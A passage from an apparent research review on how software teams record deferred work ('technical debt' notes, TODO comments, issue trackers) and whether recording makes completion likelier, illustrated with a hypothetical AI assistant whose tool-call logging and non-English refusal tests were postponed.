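| Benefits of the design | 90.1% | 85.3% | 69.1% |
| Trade-offs between alternatives | 64.2% | 64.2% | 49.4% |
| Certainty that the design would work | 85.2% | 85.2% | 46.9% |
| Weaknesses of the design | 61.7% | 55.6% | 35.8% |

Architects in the survey documented assumptions relatively often, which is encouraging because a deferral record depends on them. They documented weaknesses least often. Most thought about the weaknesses of their designs, but little more than a third regularly wrote them down, and 27% seldom or never did. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because architects tend to present good news. A deferred safeguard is a weakness by definition, so a team could keep otherwise thorough design documents and still leave it out.

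Doubts also go unrecorded. The architects often asked themselves whether a design would work, but fewer than half often recorded how sure they were. If the person who wrote the assistant team's decision record was only 60% confident that the pilot would stay at 200 users, the record would still present this as fact.

These figures are self-reported. Tang and colleagues recruited respondents, almost all in Australasia and Asia, through professional contacts, former students and forwarded emails. People who care about documentation were probably more likely to reply. If so, the true figures are lower, although the gap between how often people document assumptions and how often they document weaknesses is not necessarily smaller.

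### When developers stay silent about a shortcut

In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry*, Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 people, each with at least 17 years of experience, at a company that makes software for physical devices. They tended to record small shortcuts, and ones the team had already decided not to fix, in code comments. They tended to record larger ones in the issue tracker, especially if the team planned to return to them.

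The interviewees also described situations in which they wrote nothing. Three said that under heavy pressure they put off the note until the next day, when something else came up. Three didn't bother if they expected to fix the shortcut soon. Two left out problems in old code that they believed nobody would ever repair. Some didn't record shortcuts that seemed too small to matter, or left the note to whoever was responsible for that part of the software. One said that the team treated certain problems as common knowledge.

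Most of these are reasonable ways to save time on ordinary code, but they work badly for safeguards. At three days' work, the missing log would count as a small shortcut. In early March, the team would have thought "we'll fix it next week." Common knowledge is lost when the people who hold it leave, and Priya wasn't there.

Four interviewees said that developers pass over certain kinds of debt as unimportant, and missing tests were the main example. Li and colleagues also ran a text classifier over the company's comments, issues and code changes, and only 696 of the 18,586 admissions of debt it found, about 4%, concerned tests. The classifier makes many mistakes, and the low count alone could mean that the company tested thoroughly. Together with the interviews, though, the count suggests that missing tests are among the gaps people notice but don't write down. The assistant's refusal policy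 has such a gap, because nobody has tested its refusals in Hindi.

The interviews come from a single company, whose contact person chose whom to invite, so they can show that these motives exist but not how common they are. They also complicate studies that count admissions in code. If developers skip the note when they expect to finish soon and leave a comment when they have decided not to fix something, the comments will overrepresent work that nobody intends to do.

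Some deferrals go unrecorded because of pressure or forgetfulness, but people also stay silent to protect themselves. Li and colleagues cite a survey by Zampetti and others of 52 industrial developers and 49 open-source contributors, which found that fear of taking on responsibility discourages developers in industry from admitting technical debt. Whoever records a problem may have to fix it or be blamed for it. A few of Tang's architects gave a related reason, that a written rationale might start a long cycle of design review. Horner and Atwood add that an engineer who has worked around an official procedure may not want to document having done so.

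People often have good reason to fear recording a deferral. If a manager responds to an honest record by blocking the release and asking who let this happen, the team will learn to write vaguer records. People also learn that the record is pointless if their manager never responds to it. Either problem would be hard to fix with a template.

### Notes that could help an attacker or a lawyer

A note about a missing safeguard also shows readers where the system is weak. In *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?*, Díaz Ferreyra, Shahin and colleagues (2024) searched for 288 security terms in 8,812 admissions of technical debt from open-source projects, whose comments and issues anyone can read. Two of the researchers read each of the 546 resulting candidates and judged that 201, or 2.3% of all the admissions, pointed to a security weakness. One of these was "TODO: Validate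 port as numeric".

The researchers matched many of the notes to 25 types in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and eight of those types were on its 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous. Another 69 notes were too vague to match. The 2.3% figure probably leaves out some cases, because the search would have missed any note that used none of its terms. But the researchers didn't check whether the code beside each note was vulnerable, or whether an attacker had ever exploited it.

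They then surveyed 222 people with open-source experience, recruited through a website that pays people to take part in studies. Half tended to agree that security notes may create risks, and the rest tended to disagree. Asked to describe the possible risks in their own words, 131 mentioned exposing vulnerabilities, and one called the notes "a roadmap for exploiting vulnerabilities". Others worried that a mistaken note would give false reassurance, or that someone would paste a password into a note.

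Yet about 90% of them had written such notes themselves, though a third of the whole sample did so only rarely. The survey therefore shows that people worry about the practice, but not that worry stops many of them from writing notes. It also complicates the capture problem, because the most common motive that people added in their own words was helping collaborators, which 51 of them mentioned, while 10 wrote notes as reminders to themselves. Developers will evidently do some work to help others when it takes only one line, but a full account of the reasons takes much more work.

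Secrecy protects the assistant more when a gap is hard to detect from outside. Anyone can find out whether the assistant refuses a request in Swahili by typing one, so the company gains little by hiding the note about untested languages. A missing log is harder to detect, so a note about it would be more useful to a dishonest employee at a customer firm.

Lawyers may give the same advice for a different reason. In a lawsuit over a leaked email, a court could order the company to hand over its tracker, and the other side would find that the team had known since March that it couldn't trace leaks. Horner and Atwood write more generally that people leave out considerations that others might later hold against them. Tang's architects and Li's interviewees didn't give lawsuits as a reason for writing nothing, though neither group was asked specifically about safety gaps.

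Leaving a gap unrecorded is a weak defence, because the engineers would still know about it and could have to testify. A record showing that the team limited access to 200 people and set a date for the log might look better in court than no record. The same record would look much worse if the company had missed the date and sold the assistant to thousands more people. So the legal risk of recording a deferral depends heavily on whether the company means to act on it.

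### Restricted registers

One way to address both fears is to keep the record but limit who can read it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues recommend ways for developers to report security weaknesses only to trusted parties. Horner and Atwood suggest restricting access to rationale where privacy, security or misreading is a concern, and letting designers choose what to share.

Restriction has a price, because the people shut out may be the ones who would notice that an assumption has failed. If only the security team can read about the 200 users, a salesperson can sign a seventh customer without knowing that it matters. The company could avoid this by splitting the record. The tracker, which all staff can read, would hold the condition:

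> Safety item 14. Owner: Tomas. Due: 1 June. No access for anyone outside the pilot until this is closed.

A register open to a few named people would hold the rest, including what is missing, how someone might exploit it, which alternatives the team rejected and who objected. That way, the salesperson would know what not to do without learning how to steal a file.

Restricting access protects the register better from attackers than from courts, since it doesn't by itself shield a document from a court order. It also doesn't help an engineer who mainly fears the manager if the manager can read the register. Both papers recommend restriction without testing it, so whether people write more frankly in a restricted register is still an open question. A company that tries one could have an outside tester look for safety gaps, then check how many of the gaps missing from the register its own staff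 had known about.

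## What becomes of shortcuts that programmers record in code

Researchers know more about what happens to code comments than about any other kind of deferral record, because open-source projects keep every earlier version of their code in public. If a developer wrote "TODO: log tool calls" in 2019 and a colleague deleted the line in 2021, anyone can find both changes and see what else changed in the code that day. Outsiders can seldom trace a company's issue tracker or decision records this way. Most of the evidence therefore concerns comments, which take the least effort to write, and the shortcuts they record are mostly ordinary ones, such as clumsy design or a missing feature.

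### Finding the notes

*A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Sierra, Shihab and Kamei, 2019) traces this research to Potdar and Shihab (2014), who read 101,762 comments from four open-source projects and picked out 62 phrases that tend to signal a shortcut, such as "fixme", "probably a bug" and "hope everything will work". A program can search any project for these phrases, but it will miss shortcuts described in other words. Later researchers labelled 62,566 comments from ten projects by hand and used them to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples which words signal an admitted shortcut.

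Classifiers flag some comments that admit no debt and miss some that do. In *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used a classifier on seven frameworks for building neural networks, including TensorFlow and PyTorch. They had retrained it on comments from the same seven frameworks, yet 19% of the comments it flagged admitted no debt. In one framework, Keras, more than half admitted none. The researchers read every flagged comment and removed the mistakes. They also read 100 randomly chosen comments, found one admission of debt that the classifier had missed, and estimated from this that it catches about 85% of them. Finding two would have lowered the estimate to 73%.

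### Following a note through the code's history

Programmers save their work in *commits*, each of which records the lines added or deleted. To track notes, a program goes through the commits in order, compares the notes before and after each one, and records when each note appears and disappears.

Suppose Tomas writes his comment on 1 March and a colleague renames the file in April. A simple program would record one comment removed and another added on the same day. Correcting a spelling mistake in the comment would have the same effect. *SATDBailiff* (AlOmar, Christians and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that recognises many such cases and records them as changes to an existing comment. In a manual check, about 99% of the removals the tool reported were real.

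The tool doesn't check whether anyone did the work. In one of the paper's examples, a developer replaced "TODO: what if creation fails?" with "Bug 1402", apparently moving the problem to an issue tracker. The tool would classify that change as a rewording.

These mistakes are common enough to matter. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, rechecked 1,983 apparent removals from an earlier study. In 292 of them, about 15%, a developer had only renamed a class, moved the comment or reworded it.

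Copied comments cause a different problem because they can inflate the count of removals. *A First Look at Duplicate and Near-duplicate Self-admitted Technical Debt Comments* (Yasmin, Sheikhaei and Tian, 2022) found 3,520 identical or nearly identical comments in five projects, which fell into 1,141 groups. If Tomas pastes his comment into the code for all four of the assistant's tools and later builds one log that covers them all, a researcher may count one finished job as four removals.

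### Estimating how long notes last

Even with perfect tracking, a researcher has to decide what to do about notes that are still open when the study ends. Suppose the researcher follows ten notes for up to 400 days. Developers close three of them, on days 30, 60 and 200. The researcher loses access to two more on day 100, when the company moves that code to a private repository. The other five are still open on day 400.

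The raw share of notes closed is 3 out of 10, or 30%. This assumes that the two lost notes stayed open for all 400 days, which is unknown. Leaving them out gives 3 out of 8, or 37.5%, but ignores that both stayed open for at least 100 days.

The *Kaplan-Meier estimate*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, counts each note for as long as it is under observation. On each day that a note closes, the method multiplies the estimated share still open by the fraction of observed notes that stayed open that day.

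| Day | Notes in view beforehand | What happens | Fraction staying open | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | One closes | 9/10 | 90% |
| 60 | 9 | One closes | 8/9 | 80% |
| 100 | 8 | Two drop out of view | No change | 80% |
| 200 | 6 | One closes | 5/6 | 67% |
| 400 | 5 | The study ends | No change | 67% |

The estimated share still open is 9/10 × 8/9 × 5/6 = 0.67, so the estimated share closed is 33%. The closures on days 30 and 60 each add 10 percentage points to the share closed. The closure on day 200 adds 13.3 because only six notes were still under observation, and each is also weighted to represent part of the two missing notes.

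This works only if the lost notes would have been closed at the same rate as the others. If the company moved that code because it was about to rewrite it, both notes may have been closed within a week, in which case the true share would be at least 50%.

Studies often also report *median survival*, the time it takes for the estimated share of notes still open to fall to half. In the example, the share is still above half at day 400, so the median is unknown but longer than 400 days. A researcher who looked only at the three closed notes would correctly calculate a median of 60 days for them, but that figure would be badly misleading as a description of all ten.

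The method also doesn't show why a note closed. If the note that closed on day 60 disappeared because somebody deleted the whole file, its 10 points count toward removal but not completion, and the estimated share of notes that ended in finished work is about 23%.

### The early studies

Potdar and Shihab found notes admitting technical debt in 2.4% to 31% of files, depending on the project. Experienced developers wrote most of these notes, and the number of notes did not correlate with time pressure. Although the notes usually described work to be done later, developers removed only 26.3% to 63.5% of them.

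*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (Melin, Eisty and colleagues, 2026) summarises two later counts that were larger and more careful. Bavota and Russo (2016) studied 159 projects and found that developers eventually removed about 57% of notes. *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2017) followed notes in five open-source projects and found removal rates between 40.5% and 90.6%. When a note was removed, it was usually by the person who had written it, and the median lifetime ranged from about 18 to 172 days.

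Developers surveyed by Maldonado and colleagues said they mostly removed notes while fixing bugs or adding features, which makes those figures less encouraging than they look. The developers seem to have cleared debts that got in the way of other work, so a deferred safeguard that no new feature depends on has a poor chance of being added.

Zampetti and colleagues then went back to the same five projects to see what had happened in the code when each note vanished. They concentrated on notes attached to a *method*, a named block of code that does one job. Methods belong to larger units called classes. After discarding the false alarms, they had 1,691 removals:

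| What happened to the surrounding code | Removals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A developer deleted the whole class | 500 | 30% |
| A developer deleted the method | 236 | 14% |
| The method stayed the same | 176 | 10% |
| A developer changed the method | 779 | 46% |

Zampetti and colleagues call the removal of a note accidental if the class or method containing it was removed too. They report that 20% to 50% of removals were accidental, but their counts for individual projects are somewhat higher, ranging from 26% in Camel to 60% in Tomcat and Log4j.

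Calling a deletion "accidental" is a guess about the developer's motive, and it is sometimes wrong. A comment in Camel suggested that certain lookup methods could perhaps be removed, and a developer later removed them, so the deletion was the change the comment had proposed. Unchanged code can also be misleading. In Tomcat, a developer deleted a note as completed without changing the code beside it, probably because an earlier commit had already added the feature. In Gerrit, a comment asked for a better way to sort a list, and the developer who removed it explained that the existing order was reasonable after all. This decision is much like a director formally accepting that the assistant will have no log.

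Explanations like that one are rare. Only about 8% of the removals had a commit message that referred to the shortcut, even indirectly. The researchers found these messages by looking for wording similar to the note's, so they will have missed some. Still, an auditor who finds that a note has been removed usually won't learn why from the commit history.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how often developers removed a note because they had fixed the problem. The five projects had 3,727 notes, and developers appeared to remove 2,243 of them, or 60%. Only 779 notes, about 21% of the total, were removed in a commit that also changed the method they described. The true completion rate could be higher, because developers sometimes do the work elsewhere and because 260 of the removed notes were outside any method. It could also be lower, since changing a method doesn't necessarily fix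 the problem described in the note.

### Notes that begin in code review

Programmers add some notes about shortcuts while their code is under review. On many projects, a second programmer reviews each change and can ask for revisions before accepting it into the main code. Kashiwa, Nishikawa and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Modern Code Review*, examined 156,372 reviews from OpenStack, software for running cloud services, and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Developers added 48% of OpenStack's notes and 28% of Qt's after the review had started. In a sample of 302 such notes, reviewers had asked for 60, or about 20%.

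Kashiwa and colleagues describe a case in which a reviewer told the programmer who wrote a change to add a comment about a problem. The programmer did so, and the change was merged with the problem unsolved. The researchers suggest that a note can be a compromise that lets both people finish the review.

This makes it harder to say whether notes help. Suppose a reviewer notices that the assistant has no log and accepts a TODO in place of one. Later readers can learn from the note about a gap they might have missed, but the note may also be why the gap passed review. Without the option of a TODO, the reviewer might have held the release until Tomas built the log, or might have said nothing.

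Reviewers are slightly less likely to accept changes that contain notes about shortcuts. In OpenStack, they accepted 68% of these changes and 75% of others, and in Qt they accepted 80% and 86%. In a separate sample of 374 reviews, only seven ended in rejection because of a note, so most of the difference probably comes from the quality of the surrounding code.

The statistics also depend on whether a study counts notes removed during code review. Of the 302 sampled notes, 75 were questions for the reviewer or markers of unfinished work, which developers remove before the review ends. A study that included these notes would find far more removals and much shorter lifetimes than one that looks only at accepted code.

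### Software built on language models

*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, January 2026) is the first comparison of recorded shortcuts to include software built on large language models. It compares 159 such projects from the code-sharing site GitHub with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 projects without machine learning, all written in Python. The large-language-model projects include both tools, such as software for training or running models, and finished applications, such as chatbots.

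| | Language-model software | Machine-learning software | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in the current code that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Notes found over the whole history | 91,046 | 29,384 | 14,805 |
| Median time before a project's first note | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
| Share of notes removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Median survival of a note | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
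| Files whose first note was removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Developers of language-model software removed a slightly smaller share of their notes about shortcuts than the others did, and half of those notes remained after about a year and a half. Notes lasted longest in the other software, even though its developers removed the largest share. That can happen if those projects are older and their developers have had more time to remove notes.

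Developers removed about half of all notes but fewer than 5% of those that were the first in their file. Selvanayagam and colleagues conclude that early shortcuts become part of a file's structure, which makes them too difficult to undo. If that is right, the assistant's tool calls may remain unlogged, because "TODO: log tool calls" may well be the first note in its file.

However, these numbers are inconsistent. In the group without machine learning, 10,359 files contained at least one note, so 10,359 of the 14,805 notes were the first in their file and at most 4,446 came later. A removal rate of 55.8% means that developers removed about 8,260 notes. Even if they removed all the later notes, at least 3,800 of the removed notes would have to be first notes, but the study counts only 432. The study must have counted notes or removals differently for the two rates. Perhaps a note deleted along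 with its file counts as removed in the overall rate but not in the rate for first notes. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the contrast between half and 5% is weak evidence that early shortcuts are permanent.

The researchers also trained a model to distinguish the quarter of notes that lasted longest from the quarter that were removed soonest. It was right 82% of the time for language-model software, and notes tended to last longer if they were added in a large commit or were in a large file. Leaving out the middle half of the notes makes the task easier than predicting how long a randomly chosen note will last. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it would apply to safeguards that a team postpones in the rush before a big release.

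The researchers read a sample of 377 notes from the language-model projects to find out what they were about. They judged 211 to be real admissions of debt and could classify 143 of these. The other 68, about a third of the 211, either contained little more than the word "TODO" or gave too little context to interpret. Someone in Priya's position would have to ask whoever wrote them.

About 11% of the classified notes described work that had to wait for a change in somebody else's software, as in "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", which refers to a widely used library. This is a closing condition of a sort, because it names an event, but nobody is responsible for noticing when the event happens.

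The researchers then sorted notes by the stage of development that the code belonged to:

| Stage | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Deployment and monitoring | 30% |
| Shared code, such as logging and configuration | 24% |
| Pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) | 23% |
| Data preparation | 10% |
| Evaluation | 8% |
| Alignment | 4% |

They attribute the high share in deployment to the difficulty of running large models quickly and cheaply for many users, which leads teams to adopt temporary solutions that remain in the code.

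### Doubts about the comparison

The other 166 notes in the sample of 377, or 44%, were false positives. The researchers excluded them from their analysis of the notes' content, but the removal rates and survival times were calculated from about 135,000 notes that nobody had read.

False positives can change a measured removal rate substantially. Suppose developers remove 40% of real notes and 60% of ordinary comments. If 44% of the detected notes are really ordinary comments, the measured rate will be (0.56 × 40%) + (0.44 × 60%), or about 49%, almost exactly the published figure for language-model software. Developers could equally remove real notes more often than ordinary comments, in which case the published rate is too low. The researchers didn't check a sample from the other two groups, so classifier errors could account for all of the five to seven percentage point gaps between the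 groups.

The groups also differ in age. The machine-learning projects came from an earlier study that covered 2015 to 2021, while the language-model projects date from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers finished collecting the language-model projects in early November 2025, so a developer who wrote a note in October 2025 had only a few weeks to remove it. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of median survival accounts for this, but a raw removal rate doesn't. Selvanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of age from that of the kind of software. They also didn't separate notes written by programmers from those written by AI coding tools.

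In the language-model group, the median time between a file's creation and its first note was 1,144 days. This looks impossible for files created since November 2022, because data collection ended only about 1,100 days after that. Some of the projects may contain files that date from before then, or the calculation may be wrong.

For the machine-learning projects, the median on the same measure was 10 days in the earlier study and 441 days in this one. The researchers attribute the increase to the projects maturing and shedding many experimental files. But the time between a file's creation and its first note doesn't change as the project ages, so ageing could produce such a jump only if deleted files dropped out of the count. The researchers say they analysed the complete history, which would include those files.

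Read cautiously, the removal rates show no clear difference between language-model software and the other software. The survival times are slightly more reliable because they account for age, but they depend on the same unchecked detections.

### Why few notes in alignment code proves little

Alignment code, which developers use to adjust how a trained model behaves, contained only 4% of the notes. Selvanayagam and colleagues suggest that this work accumulates little debt because the jobs are short and developers can change one script without affecting the others. The low percentage does not show that teams leave few safeguards unfinished.

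A 4% share of the notes is low only if alignment code makes up more than 4% of the code, and the study doesn't report that figure. If alignment code makes up 2%, notes are about twice as common there as elsewhere. The 4% may also represent only about six notes, if the shares come from the 143 notes that the researchers could classify.

Most safeguards would also fall under another heading. A missing monitor belongs under deployment and monitoring, and the assistant's missing log could go there or under shared code. Those two categories hold more than half the notes, but nobody has counted how many of those notes concern safety. Most of them may be about speed or tidiness, like "TODO: implement dynamic batching".

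A comment also has to go next to some code. Programmers can note the missing log beside the line that sends an email. But nobody has written the Hindi tests for the refusal policy, so there is no test file to put a comment in. The team might list the missing tests in a spreadsheet or only mention them in a meeting.

Liu and colleagues found that, on average, only 2.5% of the notes in their seven frameworks concerned testing. They similarly warn that developers may still have made many compromises in testing, perhaps recording them in separate test-management software. The embedded-systems developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed gave a different reason, saying that people overlook missing tests because they consider them unimportant.

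Finally, the classifier was trained on older software, and Selvanayagam and colleagues expect such classifiers to miss kinds of debt that are specific to language models. A comment such as "the model still complies if the user claims to be a doctor" describes a serious gap, but a classifier trained on complaints about messy code could easily miss it because it contains no TODO and reads like a plain description.

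### Why the published rates differ so much

| Study | Software | Share of notes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Potdar and Shihab | Four open-source projects | 26.3% to 63.5% |
| Bavota and Russo | 159 open-source projects | 57% |
| Maldonado and colleagues | Five open-source projects | 40.5% to 90.6% |
| Zampetti and colleagues | The same five projects | 27.8% to 82.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Seven neural-network frameworks | 38.1% to 89.6% |
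| Selvanayagam and colleagues | Three groups of 159 projects | 49.1% to 55.8% |
| Melin and colleagues | Nine scientific projects | 15.0% to 58.6% |

Each range runs from the lowest project to the highest, except in the 2026 comparison, where it runs across the three groups and is therefore so narrow. Melin and colleagues quote Potdar and Shihab's range differently, as 39.9% to 74.6%.

Some of the variation comes from what a study counts as success. All the rates in the table measure removal. Melin and colleagues call their figures resolution rates, but they count every comment that disappeared, whether or not the debt was resolved. Studies of other kinds of records add to the confusion. *Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers* (2020), for example, reports that developers had repaid or removed 71.7% of the debts in issue trackers.

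The share of notes removed also depends on how it is calculated. Zampetti and colleagues started from Maldonado and colleagues' data but discarded duplicates and inconsistent entries. They counted a removal only if the note was attached to a method, but divided by all the notes. For Hadoop, software that spreads large computing jobs over many machines, this gives 27.8%, while counting every removal gives 30.7%.

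The choice of average can have a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues sorted notes into seven types of debt, and their removal rate for each framework matches a plain average of the rates for the types. The MXNet framework had 432 notes. Developers removed 73% of the roughly 321 notes about design, but none of the six about compatibility with other software or the one about documentation. In a plain average, the single documentation note counts as much as all the design notes together, and the rate for MXNet comes out at 42.6%. Weighting every note equally gives about 69%.

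Researchers also track notes for different lengths of time. In the example of ten notes, the estimated share closed is 20% if the researcher stops looking on day 100 and 33% if the researcher stops on day 400. Liu and colleagues excluded notes from the year before a framework's latest release, because developers had had little time to act on them. Selvanayagam and colleagues' raw removal rates include even the newest notes.

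Published lifetimes of these notes also need careful interpretation. In the projects that Melin and colleagues studied, the median time to removal averaged 279 days, but this figure leaves out the 62% of notes that developers hadn't removed, just as the 60-day median in the example leaves out seven of the ten notes.

Some of the differences are probably real. Among the nine scientific projects, developers on those with more code per contributor tended to remove a smaller share of their notes (a rank correlation of −0.78). At one extreme, Spack had about 280 lines of code per contributor, and its developers removed 59% of notes. VisIt had about 67,000 lines per contributor, and its developers removed 15%. Nine projects are too few to be sure of the pattern, and Melin and colleagues don't claim that staffing is the cause. But if each programmer has far more code to look after than they can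 read, nobody will read most of the notes, even if they are well written.

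## Whether recording a deferral makes its completion more likely

Suppose somebody at the company does eventually build the log. For the comment "TODO: log tool calls" to have made the difference, four things have to be true:

1. The comment reached someone while they could still act on it.
2. That person understood what needed doing.
3. They had the time and the authority to do it.
4. They wouldn't have done it without the comment.

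Each of these conditions is plausible, but a record needs all four to make completion more likely. If each held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 24%. There is some evidence on the first three and almost none on the fourth.

### Reaching someone in time

A code comment reaches only the people who open the file. Xavier, Montandon and Valente (2024), in *Comments or Issues*, asked 59 developers where they recommend documenting technical debt. Fourteen recommended comments for low-priority debts, which get fixed if another developer happens to come across them. Fifteen recommended opening an issue for anything that has to be visible, and one of them said that adding a debt to the team's list of work "could cause it to actually get done".

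Noticing a debt does seem to help get it fixed. *The lifecycle of Technical Debt* (Tan, Feitosa and Avgeriou, 2023) tracked 312 debts through the issue trackers and code of five projects. The debts typically existed for about a year before anyone identified them in the tracker. *Technical Debt Repayment in Practice* (Tan, 2021), the doctoral thesis this work is part of, adds that developers tended to fix them within a few days of identifying them.

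This suggests that recording debt may get it fixed sooner. If nobody knew about the debt for a year, a note on the first day might have brought the fix forward by most of that year. But a developer who has already decided to fix something may also open an issue as the first step. In projects such as Hadoop, programmers normally put an issue number in each commit message. The issue and the fix would then appear close together even if nobody learned anything from the issue.

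### Understanding the note

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?*, tested whether clear comments fare better than vague ones. They excluded tutorials and projects without usable comments from the 100 most popular Java projects on GitHub, which left 53 projects with 2,863 TODO comments. Two researchers read every comment alongside the code change that introduced it. Ten experienced engineers then sorted a sample of 50 comments, and their answers matched the researchers' about 76% of the time.

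A comment that set a task counted as clear if it named something specific to do. A comment that only raised a problem counted as clear if a reader could tell what was happening and what might need attention. About 47% of the comments were unclear, including "TODO: do something else with this anyway" and "TODO ewwww". Comments that contained only a link to an issue also counted as unclear, because somebody may later move or delete the issue.

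The researchers then looked for the code change that deleted each comment and read that change to judge whether the developer had done the work.

| | Clear comments | Poor comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comments | 1,519 | 1,344 |
| Share resolved (removed with the work done) | 15.67% | 13.24% |
| Share of removals made without doing the work | 5.93% | 29.20% |
| Average time to resolution | 99 days | 235 days |

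The gap of 2.4 percentage points in the share resolved was not statistically significant. If each comment counts as independent, the margin of error is about 2.6 points either way, so clarity might add anywhere from nothing to about five points. Wang and colleagues still conclude that developers are "more inclined to resolve high-quality TODOs", which their test doesn't support.

The other two gaps in the table were significant. The percentages imply that developers removed about 253 clear comments and 250 poor ones, leaving the work undone for about 15 of the clear comments and 73 of the poor ones. Counting removals alone would make poor comments look slightly better, at 18.6% against 16.7%. A vague comment about a safeguard may therefore be easier for a colleague to delete while tidying up.

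Some of this gap could come from how the researchers measured it. It is hard to tell whether a programmer has completed a task as vague as "do something better with this case", so a judge may be more likely to call it undone. Programming tools had also inserted 49 of the poor comments automatically. Deleting one of those may leave no work undone, and 49 is large relative to 73.

The average times need adjusting as well. For each column, Wang and colleagues averaged comments that set tasks and comments that raised problems separately, then averaged the two results, although developers had resolved far more of the first kind. Giving every resolved comment equal weight produces averages of about 110 days for clear comments and 242 days for the others, so clear comments were still resolved much sooner. But both averages leave out the roughly 85% of comments with no recorded resolution.

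Some of that 85% may be finished work. The researchers matched comments by their exact wording and the name of the file, so a comment in a renamed file counted as never removed. That is probably one reason they found so few removals compared with other studies. The comparison between clear and poor comments is still valid if developers rename files containing either kind equally often, but nobody checked this.

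Even the gap in speed may not be due to the wording. Among the ten projects with the most comments, the share of clear ones ranged from 38% in Mockito to 82% in ExoPlayer, and developers who write comments carefully may also manage their debts carefully. A clear comment is also easier to write when the author already knows the solution. "This really shouldn't be happening", another of the poor comments, suggests that its author hadn't found the cause, and better wording wouldn't have made that problem much easier to solve.

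Wang and colleagues would probably have counted "TODO: log tool calls" as clear, since it names an action and an object. They did not require an owner, a date or a reason, so their results don't show whether the issue or the decision record would have made completion more likely than the comment.

### Having the time and the authority

Most people who act on a record already knew about the problem. *Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers* found 109 repaid debts in the issue trackers of Hadoop and Camel. The people who created the debts repaid 48, the people who pointed them out repaid 52, and others repaid nine. In Hadoop, creators took 128 hours on average to repay a debt, the people who pointed it out took 1,511, and others took 5,730, although that last figure is based on three debts. In Camel the differences were not statistically significant.

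Many of the practitioners in Tan's research said they fixed their own debts partly out of a sense of responsibility. That is encouraging while Tomas is on the team, but once he leaves, the log depends on someone like Priya, and practitioners seldom fixed debts they had not introduced.

Whole projects can depend on one person in this way. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Technical Debt Management in OSS Projects*, collected 35,278 issues that developers on GitHub had labelled as technical debt, from 3,598 projects. In 69% of the projects, a single person had identified all the debts, partly because 30% of the projects had only one such issue. About a third of the projects had stopped labelling debts, and the researchers suspect that this often happens when the one person who cares about it leaves. In 27% of the projects, nobody had resolved any of the labelled debts.

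Records might also help a team get time from its managers. Some developers in Xavier and colleagues' survey said that issues provide figures for persuading management to pay for a clean-up. One suggested that five new debt issues in a week might be a reason to slow down. A record could therefore help even if nobody studied it individually. These are opinions, though, and the researchers didn't check whether any manager had responded that way.

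### Whether they would have acted anyway

To find out whether recording a deferral makes its completion more likely, you would need to compare recorded deferrals with unrecorded ones that are otherwise alike. You can't identify the unrecorded ones from a project's history. If Tomas had released the assistant without a log and hadn't recorded the deferral, his code would look the same as that of someone who had never thought about logs.

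*Automating TODO-missed Methods Detection and Patching* (2024) describes an attempt to find blocks of code that should have a TODO comment but don't. Such a program can flag code that resembles other unfinished code, but it can't determine whether the programmer knowingly put the work off or didn't notice the problem.

The other difficulty is that people choose what to record. Suppose a company defers 100 safeguards. It firmly intends to build 40 of them and completes 80% of those. It is less committed to the other 60 and completes 10% of those. Recording a safeguard does not change these rates, but staff are more likely to record the ones they mean to build. The recorded safeguards will therefore tend to have a higher completion rate than the unrecorded ones.

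| | Firmly intended | Lukewarm | Completed | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 30 | 20 | 24 + 2 = 26 | 52% |
| Not recorded | 10 | 40 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 24% |

Recording appears to double the completion rate, although by construction it has no effect at all.

The bias can also run the other way. Some of the embedded-systems developers said they didn't write a note when they expected to finish soon. If the company's staff did the same, they might record only 10 of the firmly intended safeguards and 40 of the others. The two completion rates would then swap, and recording would appear to make completion less likely. Researchers can't correct for this without knowing what people intended, which they can't learn from the code.

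Developers' accounts suggest that the intention to fix a debt sometimes comes before the record of it. *Beyond the Code* (Xavier, Ferreira et al., 2020) surveyed developers who had closed issues labelled as technical debt. Of the 27 who explained where the debt came from, 12 said that the team had taken it on deliberately to release sooner. In one of these cases, the issue recorded a plan that already existed. The developer recalled that the team had discussed the debt thoroughly and was confident of fixing it in the next release, which it did.

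Xavier and colleagues also asked developers why they had repaid the debt. Of 29 usable answers, 19 mentioned the burden the debt placed on later work. None mentioned the issue recording the debt as a reason, although the researchers hadn't asked about it. Two developers said they had done the work to get to know the code. The record may have mattered in such cases, because newcomers can't take on a job they haven't heard about.

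Developers also sometimes seem to do the work without paying attention to the note. *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments* (2021) describes a program that looks for comments about finished work. In 100 Python projects, it found five that developers later deleted and 18 more that were still in the code. The developers who finished the work may never have read the comments, or may have forgotten to delete them. The numbers are small, and the 18 were only "potential" cases when the researchers proposed removing them.

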